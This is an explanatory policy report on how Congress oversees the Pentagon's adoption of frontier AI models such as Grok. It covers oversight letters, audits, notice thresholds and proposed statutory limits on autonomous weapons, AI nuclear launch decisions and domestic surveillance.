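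A letter and a hold changed the administration's stated practice in under three months. But the change rested on a White House aide's assurance to Grassley, a senior senator of the president's own party, and the Justice Department elaborated on the opinion in 2019, according to the law journal article *Minority Party Need Not Inquire*. A Democrat writing to Hegseth in 2026 could not rely on that nine-year-old assurance. Holds also lost some of their power in September 2025, when Senate Republicans changed the chamber's practice so that it could confirm many civilian nominees in a single vote.

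Even a committee chairman may struggle to get an answer from the Pentagon. On September 23, 2025, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its ranking member, wrote to Hegseth about military strikes on boats said to be carrying drugs. They requested the orders that had started the operations and cited two defence acts that require the department to share such orders, according to Seapower's *Release From the Senate Armed Services Committee*. They wrote again on October 6 about the legal basis for the strikes, and published both letters on October 31 (Roll Call, 2025). Publishing them suggests that Wicker was unhappy with the response, since a chairman seldom publicizes private letters to a secretary of his own party otherwise.

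### The statute for seven members

A 1928 law gives small groups of committee members a stronger claim to agency information than any single member has. Any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, can request information from a federal agency on any matter within their committee's jurisdiction without the chair's agreement. Under the law, the agency "shall" provide it.

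The main court test of the 1928 law arose from a 2017 request for records about the Trump Organization's lease of the Old Post Office building in Washington, the site of its hotel. Elijah Cummings, the House committee's ranking Democrat, and seven colleagues sent the request to the General Services Administration. The agency refused, saying that individual members have no oversight authority of their own, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. When the members cited the 1928 law, the agency sent a one-page refusal that didn't mention it.

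The members sued. According to Public Citizen, which supported their argument, a district judge dismissed the case in August 2018, holding that the right belonged to Congress as a whole. An appeals panel reversed that decision by two votes to one in December 2020, and the full court declined to rehear the case in August 2022. Writing for the judges who supported denying a rehearing, Judge Patricia Millett said that refusing someone information they are entitled to by statute is a concrete, personal injury, the kind a plaintiff must show to sue (D.C. Circuit, 2022).

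The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in May 2023, but the members dropped it in June. The justices then set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, according to the Supreme Court docket for *No. 22-425*. The lawsuit ended more than six years after the first request, with no binding ruling that members can sue under the 1928 law and no decision on whether the agency had to hand over the records.

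The law is still in force and covers the Department of Defense, and the committees it names have a broad interest in how agencies buy things. Gary Peters, who questioned Anthropic's exclusion in May 2026, was the ranking member of the Senate committee and would have needed only four colleagues to join him in requesting the xAI agreement or any review of Grok. There is no public sign that members of either chamber have tried this with the AI awards. A refusal would probably have led to another long lawsuit, but the department would have had to explain why it was refusing a request backed by a statute and could not simply have cited its discretion.

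### Which awards require notice

The simplest way for Congress to learn of an agreement before the Pentagon signs it is to require notice by law. For prototype agreements, the U.S. Code requires notice only above $500 million, so the requirement did not cover the July 2025 awards, which were capped at $200 million each. A version of the Code updated in September 2026 had the same thresholds.

| Expected cost | What the department must do | What the committees receive |
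|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | Meet the ordinary entry conditions | No notice |
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | The head of the contracting office signs a written determination | No notice |
| Prototype, over $500 million | A more senior official signs a written determination | Notice at least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior official signs a written determination | Notice at the time |

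At their full ceilings, the AI awards fall in the second row. But the law refers to what the department expects to pay, and the department had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. If officials expected to spend far less than the ceiling, they may not have had to make even the internal determination.

Another section of the same title of the U.S. Code requires the department to notify the defence committees within 15 days when it awards a contract or other agreement worth more than $10 million through a prize competition. The department would therefore have to give Congress the name of a company that won an $11 million agreement this way, but it did not have to give such notice of a $200 million prototype agreement with xAI. Lowering the $500 million threshold to $100 million would have covered all four awards if officials measured them by their ceilings.

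The Pentagon hasn't published the prices or legal form of the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, so outsiders can't tell whether it had to notify Congress. If any of them was a follow-on production deal worth more than $100 million, the committees should have received a notice when it was signed. That notice would cover the determinations about cost, competition and national security need, but the law doesn't require it to mention safety tests.

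An earlier defence act required a yearly report to Congress on prototype agreements, listing the participants, payments, purpose and status of each. The report had to be unclassified and carry no marking that limited its circulation. Such a report can show that the department paid xAI and what for, but only after the year has ended.

### Conditions on money

Congress most reliably gets the department to respond by withholding money until it receives what it asked for. For example, in the defence act signed in December 2025, less than three months after Wicker and Reed's first letter, Congress withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the department supplied unedited video of the boat strikes. The sum was tiny for the Pentagon, but withholding it affected the secretary personally.

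Congress could set a similar condition for AI. For example, it could bar the department from spending more than half of the money for GenAI.mil until the department had sent the committees its test results for each model on the platform. If the condition covered new agreements, it would apply before an award, and it would not rely on voluntary disclosure. Late paperwork could also delay a useful tool, so a careful drafter would let the secretary waive the condition in an emergency but require the waiver to be reported.

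The legal force of such an instruction depends on where appropriators put it. A condition in the Senate's defence spending bill for fiscal year 2027 would bind the department only if both chambers kept it and the president signed the bill. An instruction in the explanatory statement that accompanies the bill is usually not law. Agencies tend to follow these statements anyway, because the appropriators who write them also decide the next year's budget.

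### What the auditors found

GAO, Congress's audit agency, has produced the most detailed public evidence of any of these tools. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) responded to a request by Peters and Thom Tillis, a Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee. The two senators got a substantial answer about AI purchases, but they had asked an agency that works for Congress.

GAO's auditors mention the July 2025 awards only briefly, but they confirm that all four were other transaction agreements, which the department's announcement had left unclear. For the Google and xAI awards, the earlier public evidence of this came from the trade press. GAO also repeated its earlier finding that such agreements could bring less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

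GAO mainly criticised the Department of Defense and three other agencies for not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI. Officials said their policies didn't require it. The gap is a particular problem for prototypes, which agencies buy in order to learn from them. An official considering Grok for a wider role in 2026 had no standard performance rating to consult and, on GAO's account, no systematic record of lessons. The department accepted the recommendation to start keeping such a record.

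GAO audits are slow. GAO worked on this one from October 2024 to April 2026, and the 44 contracts and agreements it analysed closely all dated from before March 2025. By the time GAO published the audit, the department had already decided to put Grok on classified systems.

A 2024 Senate committee report led to the second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. It covers "responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials told GAO the programme's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI.

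When the department announced its awards to four frontier developers on July 14, 2025, its main forum for discussing responsible AI had not met for at least six months. Other officials may have looked at the companies' safety records, but anyone with a warning about Grok would have had to raise it elsewhere. The office that runs the programme had also filled only three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

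GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that four said none of the project's requirements matched the department's own responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten is a small sample of the department's 378 AI projects, but the answers are still evidence against Michael's assurance that people in a hierarchical department follow the written principles.

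Auditors can recommend changes but can't order them. According to GAO, the department followed its advice on AI strategy and issued a new one in November 2023. The recommendations in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study of the department's AI workforce, have fared worse. Among other things, GAO had asked for a timetable for identifying which staff do AI work, and in September 2025 it was still waiting for an update. Its October 2026 report suggested that Congress consider directing the department to act on earlier AI recommendations, which suggests GAO doubted that persuasion would work.

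GAO's access to the suppliers' records is limited. A prototype agreement with payments of more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records until three years after the final payment. But the requirement does not apply to a company that, in the previous year, signed no other agreement allowing a government audit, an exemption that could easily cover an AI developer new to defence work. The department can also waive the requirement if it tells Congress and GAO first. It isn't publicly known whether any of the four AI agreements gives GAO this access.

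The DoD Inspector General evaluated the department's AI office before the 2025 awards. It found that key policies were still in draft in June 2024, more than two years after the deputy secretary had ordered an AI policy, and that other parts of the department were unclear about the office's role. These problems left the office poorly placed to insist on a review of suppliers, though it had another year to improve before the awards.

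Hegseth began an overhaul of the inspector general's office in autumn 2025. House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected in a letter that November and quoted experts who called the overhaul "a coordinated assault on oversight". The office has kept publishing, and in May 2026 it evaluated the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. Two Democrats, Crow and Warren, cited the evaluation in a letter to Hegseth. Members often cite watchdog reports because a secretary finds it harder to dismiss findings from his own inspector general than criticism from an opposition senator.

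### Two requests from autumn 2026

In September 2026, days after news reports about the false intelligence on a Chinese ship and the school strike in Minab, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ask for inspectors general to investigate. The three were the leading Democrats on the Senate's Intelligence Committee, Armed Services Committee and defence appropriations subcommittee, so hardly anyone in the minority had more influence over the Pentagon.

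According to IANS, the senators wanted investigators to have unrestricted access, examine both incidents and find out whether the department had kept quiet about other serious failures of AI targeting. They also asked for more of the findings to be made public. A defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from pursuing an investigation that requires information about sensitive operations or intelligence, if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress. Both incidents could fall under this power, so the senators needed Hegseth to promise not to use it.

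As of early December 2026, neither Hegseth nor Clayton appears to have made that promise publicly, and no inspector general appears to have announced an investigation in response. One may have begun an investigation without announcing it, especially on classified matters. There are grounds for pessimism, though, because senators asked Hegseth in a July letter for the complete, unredacted investigation of the Minab strike (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), and the department had still not released its findings in late November.

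In late October, Democratic Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump, asking the White House to keep its staff's exchanges with Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and to brief them privately by 5 p.m. on November 11. Trump had reportedly spent hours with Grok during a meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later, but there is no evidence that the chatbot's answer decided the matter, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

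The Democrats who wrote to the White House asked for a briefing on supplier contracts, security safeguards, access to data and any past incidents of concern, Wilkinson reported. Other Democrats had asked the Pentagon similar questions. But because this letter went to the White House, even a full reply might have revealed nothing about the versions of Grok on military networks.

The letter's two demands had different legal backing. House Judiciary Democrats (2026), who published the letter, cited the law that makes presidential records public property. If the chats are presidential records, Trump's staff must keep them even if no one asks. A White House official told Politico that staff keep every record the law requires them to keep, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. The official did not say whether the White House counts chats with Grok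 among those records. No law required the briefing, and the deadline passed with no public sign that one had taken place.

### Whether letters still work

Members have sensible reasons to keep writing letters that they must expect the department to ignore. A letter takes little effort, gives reporters a story and creates a dated record. Because of that record, Hegseth could not credibly claim in late February 2026 that nobody had asked him about Grok's past behaviour. A letter can also form the basis of a bill. Jim Banks asked officials in May 2026 which incidents developers should have to report, and by October he and Kirsten Gillibrand had put forward a bill that would require such reports.

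The department's response to the Grok letters was discouraging. It widened Grok's role after each round of objections, and in July Warren was still complaining that it refused to answer. The most informative documents about its dealings with AI suppliers came out when it was dealing with a court or a disclosure law. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed Michael's emails and the memorandum behind the supply chain risk designation, a lawsuit over gas turbines revealed Grok's place in Project Maven, and a public records request revealed the department's interest in an OpenAI system with fewer refusals.

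The successful letters had similar leverage behind them. Grassley could delay a nominee. Wicker and Reed led the committee that writes the Senate's defence bill, and Banks belonged to the majority on that committee. Peters and Tillis wrote to auditors whose job is to answer Congress. Those who signed the Grok letters asked good questions but had no comparable leverage while their party was in the minority.

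The letters may have made officials more careful in private, for instance by prompting extra checks before Grok reached GenAI.mil. But a member who wants to get documents, and not just put a concern on record, would do better to combine a letter with another tool, such as the seven-member statute or a request to GAO.

### What changes in January 2027

The unanswered letters may matter more after the November 2026 election. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). They will chair the committees in both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Until then, Republicans keep the chairs and the power to issue subpoenas.

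Before the election, Raw Story's *Trump faces demand for answers over his secret 'deeply disturbing' habit* (2026) reported that Raskin and Garcia were expected to lead the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees if their party won. Warner, Reed and Coons would be natural candidates to lead their Senate panels. The Armed Services Committees matter most for the Pentagon because they hold its classified briefings and write the defence bill. Warren will be in the majority but will still need her committee or its chair to issue a subpoena.

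Under a new chair, the first change may be in how officials treat an ordinary letter. The Justice Department's 2017 opinion recognises that chairs have authority to conduct oversight that other members lack. In February 2026, Jon Ossoff and his colleagues asked whether anyone had reviewed Grok's past incidents before the Pentagon adopted it. If a new chair sent Hegseth the same question, he could no longer treat answering it as a courtesy.

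He could still refuse, and enforcement would be slow. A committee can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The committee can also sue. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed McGahn, the recipient of the 2017 opinion, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. A dispute of similar length that began in February 2027 would end in about March 2029, after Trump's term ends, and several new versions of Grok would probably have been released by then.

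New laws will also be difficult to pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, and Democrats will have far fewer. The yearly defence and spending bills are more promising because Trump needs them too. Democratic chairs could put a lower notice threshold or a condition on AI funding into their first drafts, and Republicans would have to bargain to remove it.

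A committee could also subpoena the suppliers. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google hold their own safety tests, incident logs and correspondence with the department, and they cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. A company could object that the papers are classified or contain trade secrets, but a committee can agree to read them in private. Companies have had good reason to stay quiet since Michael counted Anthropic's public statements against it. A subpoena would let a chief executive tell the Pentagon that the company had no choice but to disclose.

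## Whether limits on military use belong in contracts, policy or law

The committees that change hands in January 2027 could also write limits on military AI into law. So far, most of the debate has been about limits in suppliers' contracts, like the two that Anthropic defended, and in the department's directives, which are standing orders to the whole organization. People who agree on a limit can still disagree about whether it belongs in a contract, a directive or a law.

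### One rule in three places

A rule against using AI to track Americans through location records the department has bought would have quite different effects in a contract, a directive and a statute, even if the wording were identical.

| | Contract | Department directive | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | The two sides can change it in private, and the department can end it | The department can revise or waive it | Lasts until Congress changes it, normally with the president's signature |
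| Coverage | One supplier's models | Every system that fits the directive's definitions | Every system that fits the law's definitions |
| Visibility to Congress | Little, unless a committee obtains the text | The text is public, but notice of changes and waivers can come up to 30 days late | Public before the vote |
| Enforcement | The supplier, which may not see how the department uses its model | Commanders and the inspector general | Congress, through hearings and money, and sometimes the courts |

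Contracts can set limits faster than legislation. A developer that discovers a weakness in its model can refuse the next day to sell it for certain jobs, whereas Congress might need two years to agree on a definition. But if Google's contract banned the tracking of Americans and SpaceX's did not, an analyst could switch from Gemini to Grok for that work.

Contractual limits have also become riskier for suppliers. Under Trump's June 2026 memorandum, a company can lose its contract over them, and Crowell & Moring notes that the termination can be "for default or for convenience". When the government ends a contract for convenience, it normally pays for the work done. When it terminates for default, it treats the company as having broken the contract, which later buyers can hold against the company.

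A department directive applies to every supplier, and an officer who ignores it can face discipline, but the officials it restrains can also rewrite it. A statute takes that power away from them, but it can be hard to enforce. People whom the military tracks in secret are unlikely to find out, and judges usually dismiss lawsuits from people who can't show that a programme affected them. Congress can strengthen a ban by refusing to fund the prohibited activity, which gives the department's lawyers and accountants a reason to stop it.

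Another advantage of statutes, which the argument over Anthropic tended to obscure, is that a new ban would narrow every contract with a lawful-use clause without anyone renegotiating it, because such a clause allows only what the law allows. Officials who insisted on "any lawful use" have therefore made the content of the law more important.

Congress can also order the department to write the rule. Section 1642 of the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee sent to the full U.S. Senate in June 2026 would require the defence secretary to issue binding security standards for AI agents by December 15, 2027. The standards would have to cover what agents may do, which data they may access and who can change those permissions. Section 1646 would require officials to brief the defence committees every year on which models they plan to add to or remove from GenAI.mil, and to explain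 any change to the plan within 30 days. Officials could still choose Grok, but they would have to tell the committees why. Having the department write the rules is reasonable for technical details that change every few months. It works less well for a basic limit, because the department could write a weak one and still meet the deadline.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

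The most important existing limit is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its main requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

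Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that the directive requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, after which the weapon may operate by itself. It does not require a person to approve every shot, though many readers think it does.

Much then depends on the meaning of "appropriate". A ship's captain who switches on an automatic defence against incoming missiles makes a fairly specific decision, because the system will fire only at fast objects heading for the ship and the danger will pass in minutes. A commander who sends a drone to look for armoured vehicles over 200 square kilometres for six hours also makes a decision, but knows much less about what the drone will hit. The directive can allow both, and it doesn't specify how little judgement is too little.

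Weapons that need review are reviewed twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces can use them. In the first review, the department's head of policy, its head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, is the head of research and engineering. The head of acquisition takes his place in the second review. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

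Congress has gradually required the department to disclose more about how it applies the directive, though it has not set the directive's standard. The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The next year's act added annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues noticed that this last rule does not require officials to tell the committees when a waiver runs past its expected end.

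This history weakens the usual argument that policy adapts quickly and law doesn't. The department took more than ten years to produce the 2023 version of the directive, while Congress passed laws about it three years in a row. Those laws dealt only with notice, though, which is easier to agree on than the design of weapons.

In the June memorandum, Trump told the department to move faster, giving Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive. He also ordered Hegseth to review it every year, which puts the directive on a fixed revision schedule for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Whether Hegseth has issued the update is unconfirmed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, recommended tighter definitions because different groups mean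 different things by "autonomous weapons".

For frontier models, the larger problem is that the directive governs only weapons. If a targeting system recommends a building and an officer orders a cruise missile to hit it, a person has selected the target, so the missile is not autonomous under the directive, however little time the officer had to check. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system. Unless the department adopts something similar, the directive probably does not cover most of the targeting work in which Claude and Grok have reportedly been used, and it does not apply to surveillance or to a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports.

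### What the Senate committee approved in June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write the directive's standard into law, in more detail, through sections 1647 and 1653 of its defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of these provisions. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

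In practice, the framework requires that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. They must also get enough data to follow what it is doing and be able to take manual control if something fails. Engineers can build to these requirements and testers can check them, which makes them a clear improvement on the directive's single adjective.

The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After the strike on the school in Minab, which reportedly resulted from an old database entry, such records could have shown investigators within hours which entry the system used, how old it was and whether anyone had opened the newer images. The records would not by themselves have prevented the strike. Recording the "logic" will be harder with a language model. A supplier can save the question, the documents the model retrieved and the answer, but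 the model's explanation of an answer does not always match how it produced that answer.

The committee would write the directive's review process into law and make the department's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That is the right test for a model that an enemy may try to deceive. But the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Unless Congress rejected that cut, the office would have to take on the extra testing with a third of the money.

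A central repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The false report about the Chinese ship, which almost led to a boarding, seems to be the kind of near miss that officials should record there.

The framework's clearest rule prohibits the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, had sought such a ban in 2023. Because the rule does not require anyone to decide what is "appropriate", it would be the hardest part of the framework for a later official to weaken through interpretation.

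The bill would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This ban resembles one of the two limits over which Anthropic lost its place as a supplier, but it would also apply to Grok, GPT and Gemini.

### From two Democratic bills to the committee text

The framework came mainly from a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8, 2026. The Republican majority agreed to include their language in the base text of the defence bill, so supporters did not need a separate vote to add it.

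The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Kelly had introduced the Senate version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, four days before the Coons–Reed bill, and the committee's sentence about ultimate human responsibility matches his almost word for word. Local coverage gave Kelly more of the credit. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as his and reports that it would effectively override the changes Trump had ordered to the directive. The override would be only partial, because Hegseth could still rewrite the directive as long as it met the statutory minimum.

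Kelly defined "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the setting in which a weapon works, to supervise or stop it, and to make sure its use is legal. He qualified this in several ways. His design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the ability to supervise or stop a weapon is required "when appropriate given system design". These phrases are sensible for a missile that arrives in 20 seconds, which nobody can usefully supervise. But a manufacturer could design a drone with no means of recall and then argue that recall is not appropriate given the design. The effect of the final act will depend a good deal on how much of this wording survives.

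Kelly's bill is stricter about testing. The operational testing office would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision, after independent testers had tried to jam and deceive it, and retest it after every significant software update. The office would also publish its testing standards within 18 months, which would let outsiders judge the method without seeing any results. His repository would include cases in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. The cases where nobody fired are probably the most useful to collect, since they reveal a fault before it kills someone.

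Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal, and they would have to practise identifying targets by hand. Without that practice, a person who has relied on software for three years may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong, which would weaken any promise of human control.

The committee approved the whole defence bill on June 11 by 18 votes to 9 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer). Kelly voted against it even though it included his provision, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

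### Where Gillibrand, Schiff and Slotkin wanted more

Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had a separate proposal. According to the Arms Control Association, the Democratic senators' proposals had more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee's text. The committee's ban sounds broad, but analysts who run a model over the purchased location records of two million phones, without looking for anyone in particular, can argue that they are not monitoring individuals. A more specific rule would explicitly cover purchased data and define the violation as either the search itself or only the resulting list of names.

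Gillibrand's bill would also ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, a ban the committee left out. Under the committee's text, a president would still have to decide to launch, but an AI system could have chosen the targets and estimated how many people each option would kill. With perhaps ten minutes to decide, the president would have little chance of checking either. But a broad ban on nuclear targeting might also cover software that only sorts satellite pictures of missile sites, even though analysts already have far more pictures than they can examine. A narrower ban, on letting AI select or rank the targets, would avoid most of that problem.

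Schiff went furthest on command responsibility. His *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, regardless of how much AI had contributed. It would bar a system from enlarging its own list of targets or its area of operation. The bill also covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to rank targets or recommend them to people. It therefore comes closer than the directive to covering the way the military uses Maven, though lawyers could still dispute whether targeting software is part of a "weapon system".

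Another of Schiff's rules would bar drones that lose contact with their operators from picking targets that an authorized person had not already selected. The committee's text is milder, since it calls for a fail-safe that allows manual control.

Schiff's bill also tries to address the department's ability to change its own rules. It would require these weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI as they stood on January 1, 2025, before Trump's second term began. Officials could still revise the principles, but they would have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect, and the old version would remain the legal minimum. Congress could use the same method for Directive 3000.09 by naming the 2023 version in a statute.

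### Why the narrower text, and what critics dislike

The committee's text is narrower, it seems, mainly because it had to get past a Republican majority. Most sponsors of the stand-alone bills were Democrats, and none of those bills had an obvious route to a vote. A framework built on a phrase the department has used since 2012 was much easier to accept. Alongside the limits, the text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

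A better reason for caution is that a detailed statute can become obsolete. A rule written in 2026 about "operators" may make little sense in 2029 if one person is supervising 500 drones. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause, under which the rules would expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed them. Congress would then have to review the evidence regularly. But it could also let the limits lapse when members were busy with something else, so a sunset clause suits testing procedures better than it suits the nuclear ban.

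Supporters of tighter limits object that the framework endorses autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reads it as largely accepting the Pentagon's embrace of them, and the same bill provides for a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. The association says the bill requires the command, but according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill only permits it. Either way, the committee expects the armed forces to use many more of these weapons. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), was still calling for "robust guardrails" in the defence bill on October 22. But a law that ignored autonomous weapons would not stop the department from building them, so this objection is an argument for a treaty or an outright ban, neither of which had enough votes to pass.

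The opposite worry is that such rules burden commanders. Hegseth's January strategy listed testing and certification among the things that slow the department down, and Trump's June memorandum told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Retesting after every significant update, as Kelly proposed, is hard to combine with Hegseth's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release. If a supplier updated a weapon's model every two months, the testing office would have to examine that weapon six times a year.

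Schiff's rules would hinder the military more in combat. An enemy who knew that American drones stop choosing targets when they lose contact would have a strong reason to jam them. And if the department again attacked 2,000 targets in 96 hours, as it did in Iran, a commander who approved each one would have less than three minutes per target, even without sleeping. Schiff allows a commander to take responsibility for a whole class of attacks instead, which makes his rule workable but again raises the question of how specific a human decision has to be.

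The objection about burdens is much weaker for the records and the repository, because software can save its own data and officers can report near misses after the fighting ends. The nuclear ban would not burden commanders either, provided that the department has no plans to let a machine decide on nuclear use. If negotiators wanted to shorten the framework, keeping those three parts would give Congress the most benefit with the least burden on people in the field.

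### What became of the limits

Subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee would give the department a year from enactment to revise its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, including Directive 3000.09, compared with the 90 days Trump had allowed. The revised policy would need procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and stop each use of force. Those procedures would help establish blame, but unlike the Senate committee, the House would leave most of the policy's substance to the department.

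In its one-page summary of the defense bill, *FY27 NDAA*, the House committee promised to accelerate autonomous systems and did not mention any restrictions on them. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The two chambers released texts on December 8 that still differed, according to Aviation Week, and it is not confirmed whether either text includes the human-judgement framework, the nuclear launch ban or the surveillance ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention these limits in its announcement. The House text has sections on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on operational autonomy for unmanned surface vessels, but neither heading shows whether the text includes the limits. Reed helped write the framework and released the Senate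 text jointly with the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, so the framework has a better chance than most proposals from the minority.

That is far from a guarantee. On December 9, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* that measures to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely had been dropped from the bill. Negotiators could have dropped the AI limits too, or replaced the Senate's rules with the House's order to update the policy.

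Even if the final act includes the framework, the directive's waivers could undo much of it. Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate committee's version did not directly address them. If the deputy secretary can still waive the review in an emergency, the new law will be weakest in wartime, when the department is most likely to want an exception. As of December 9, 2026, no final vote or presidential signature had been reported, and Directive 3000.09 was still the main limit on autonomous weapons.
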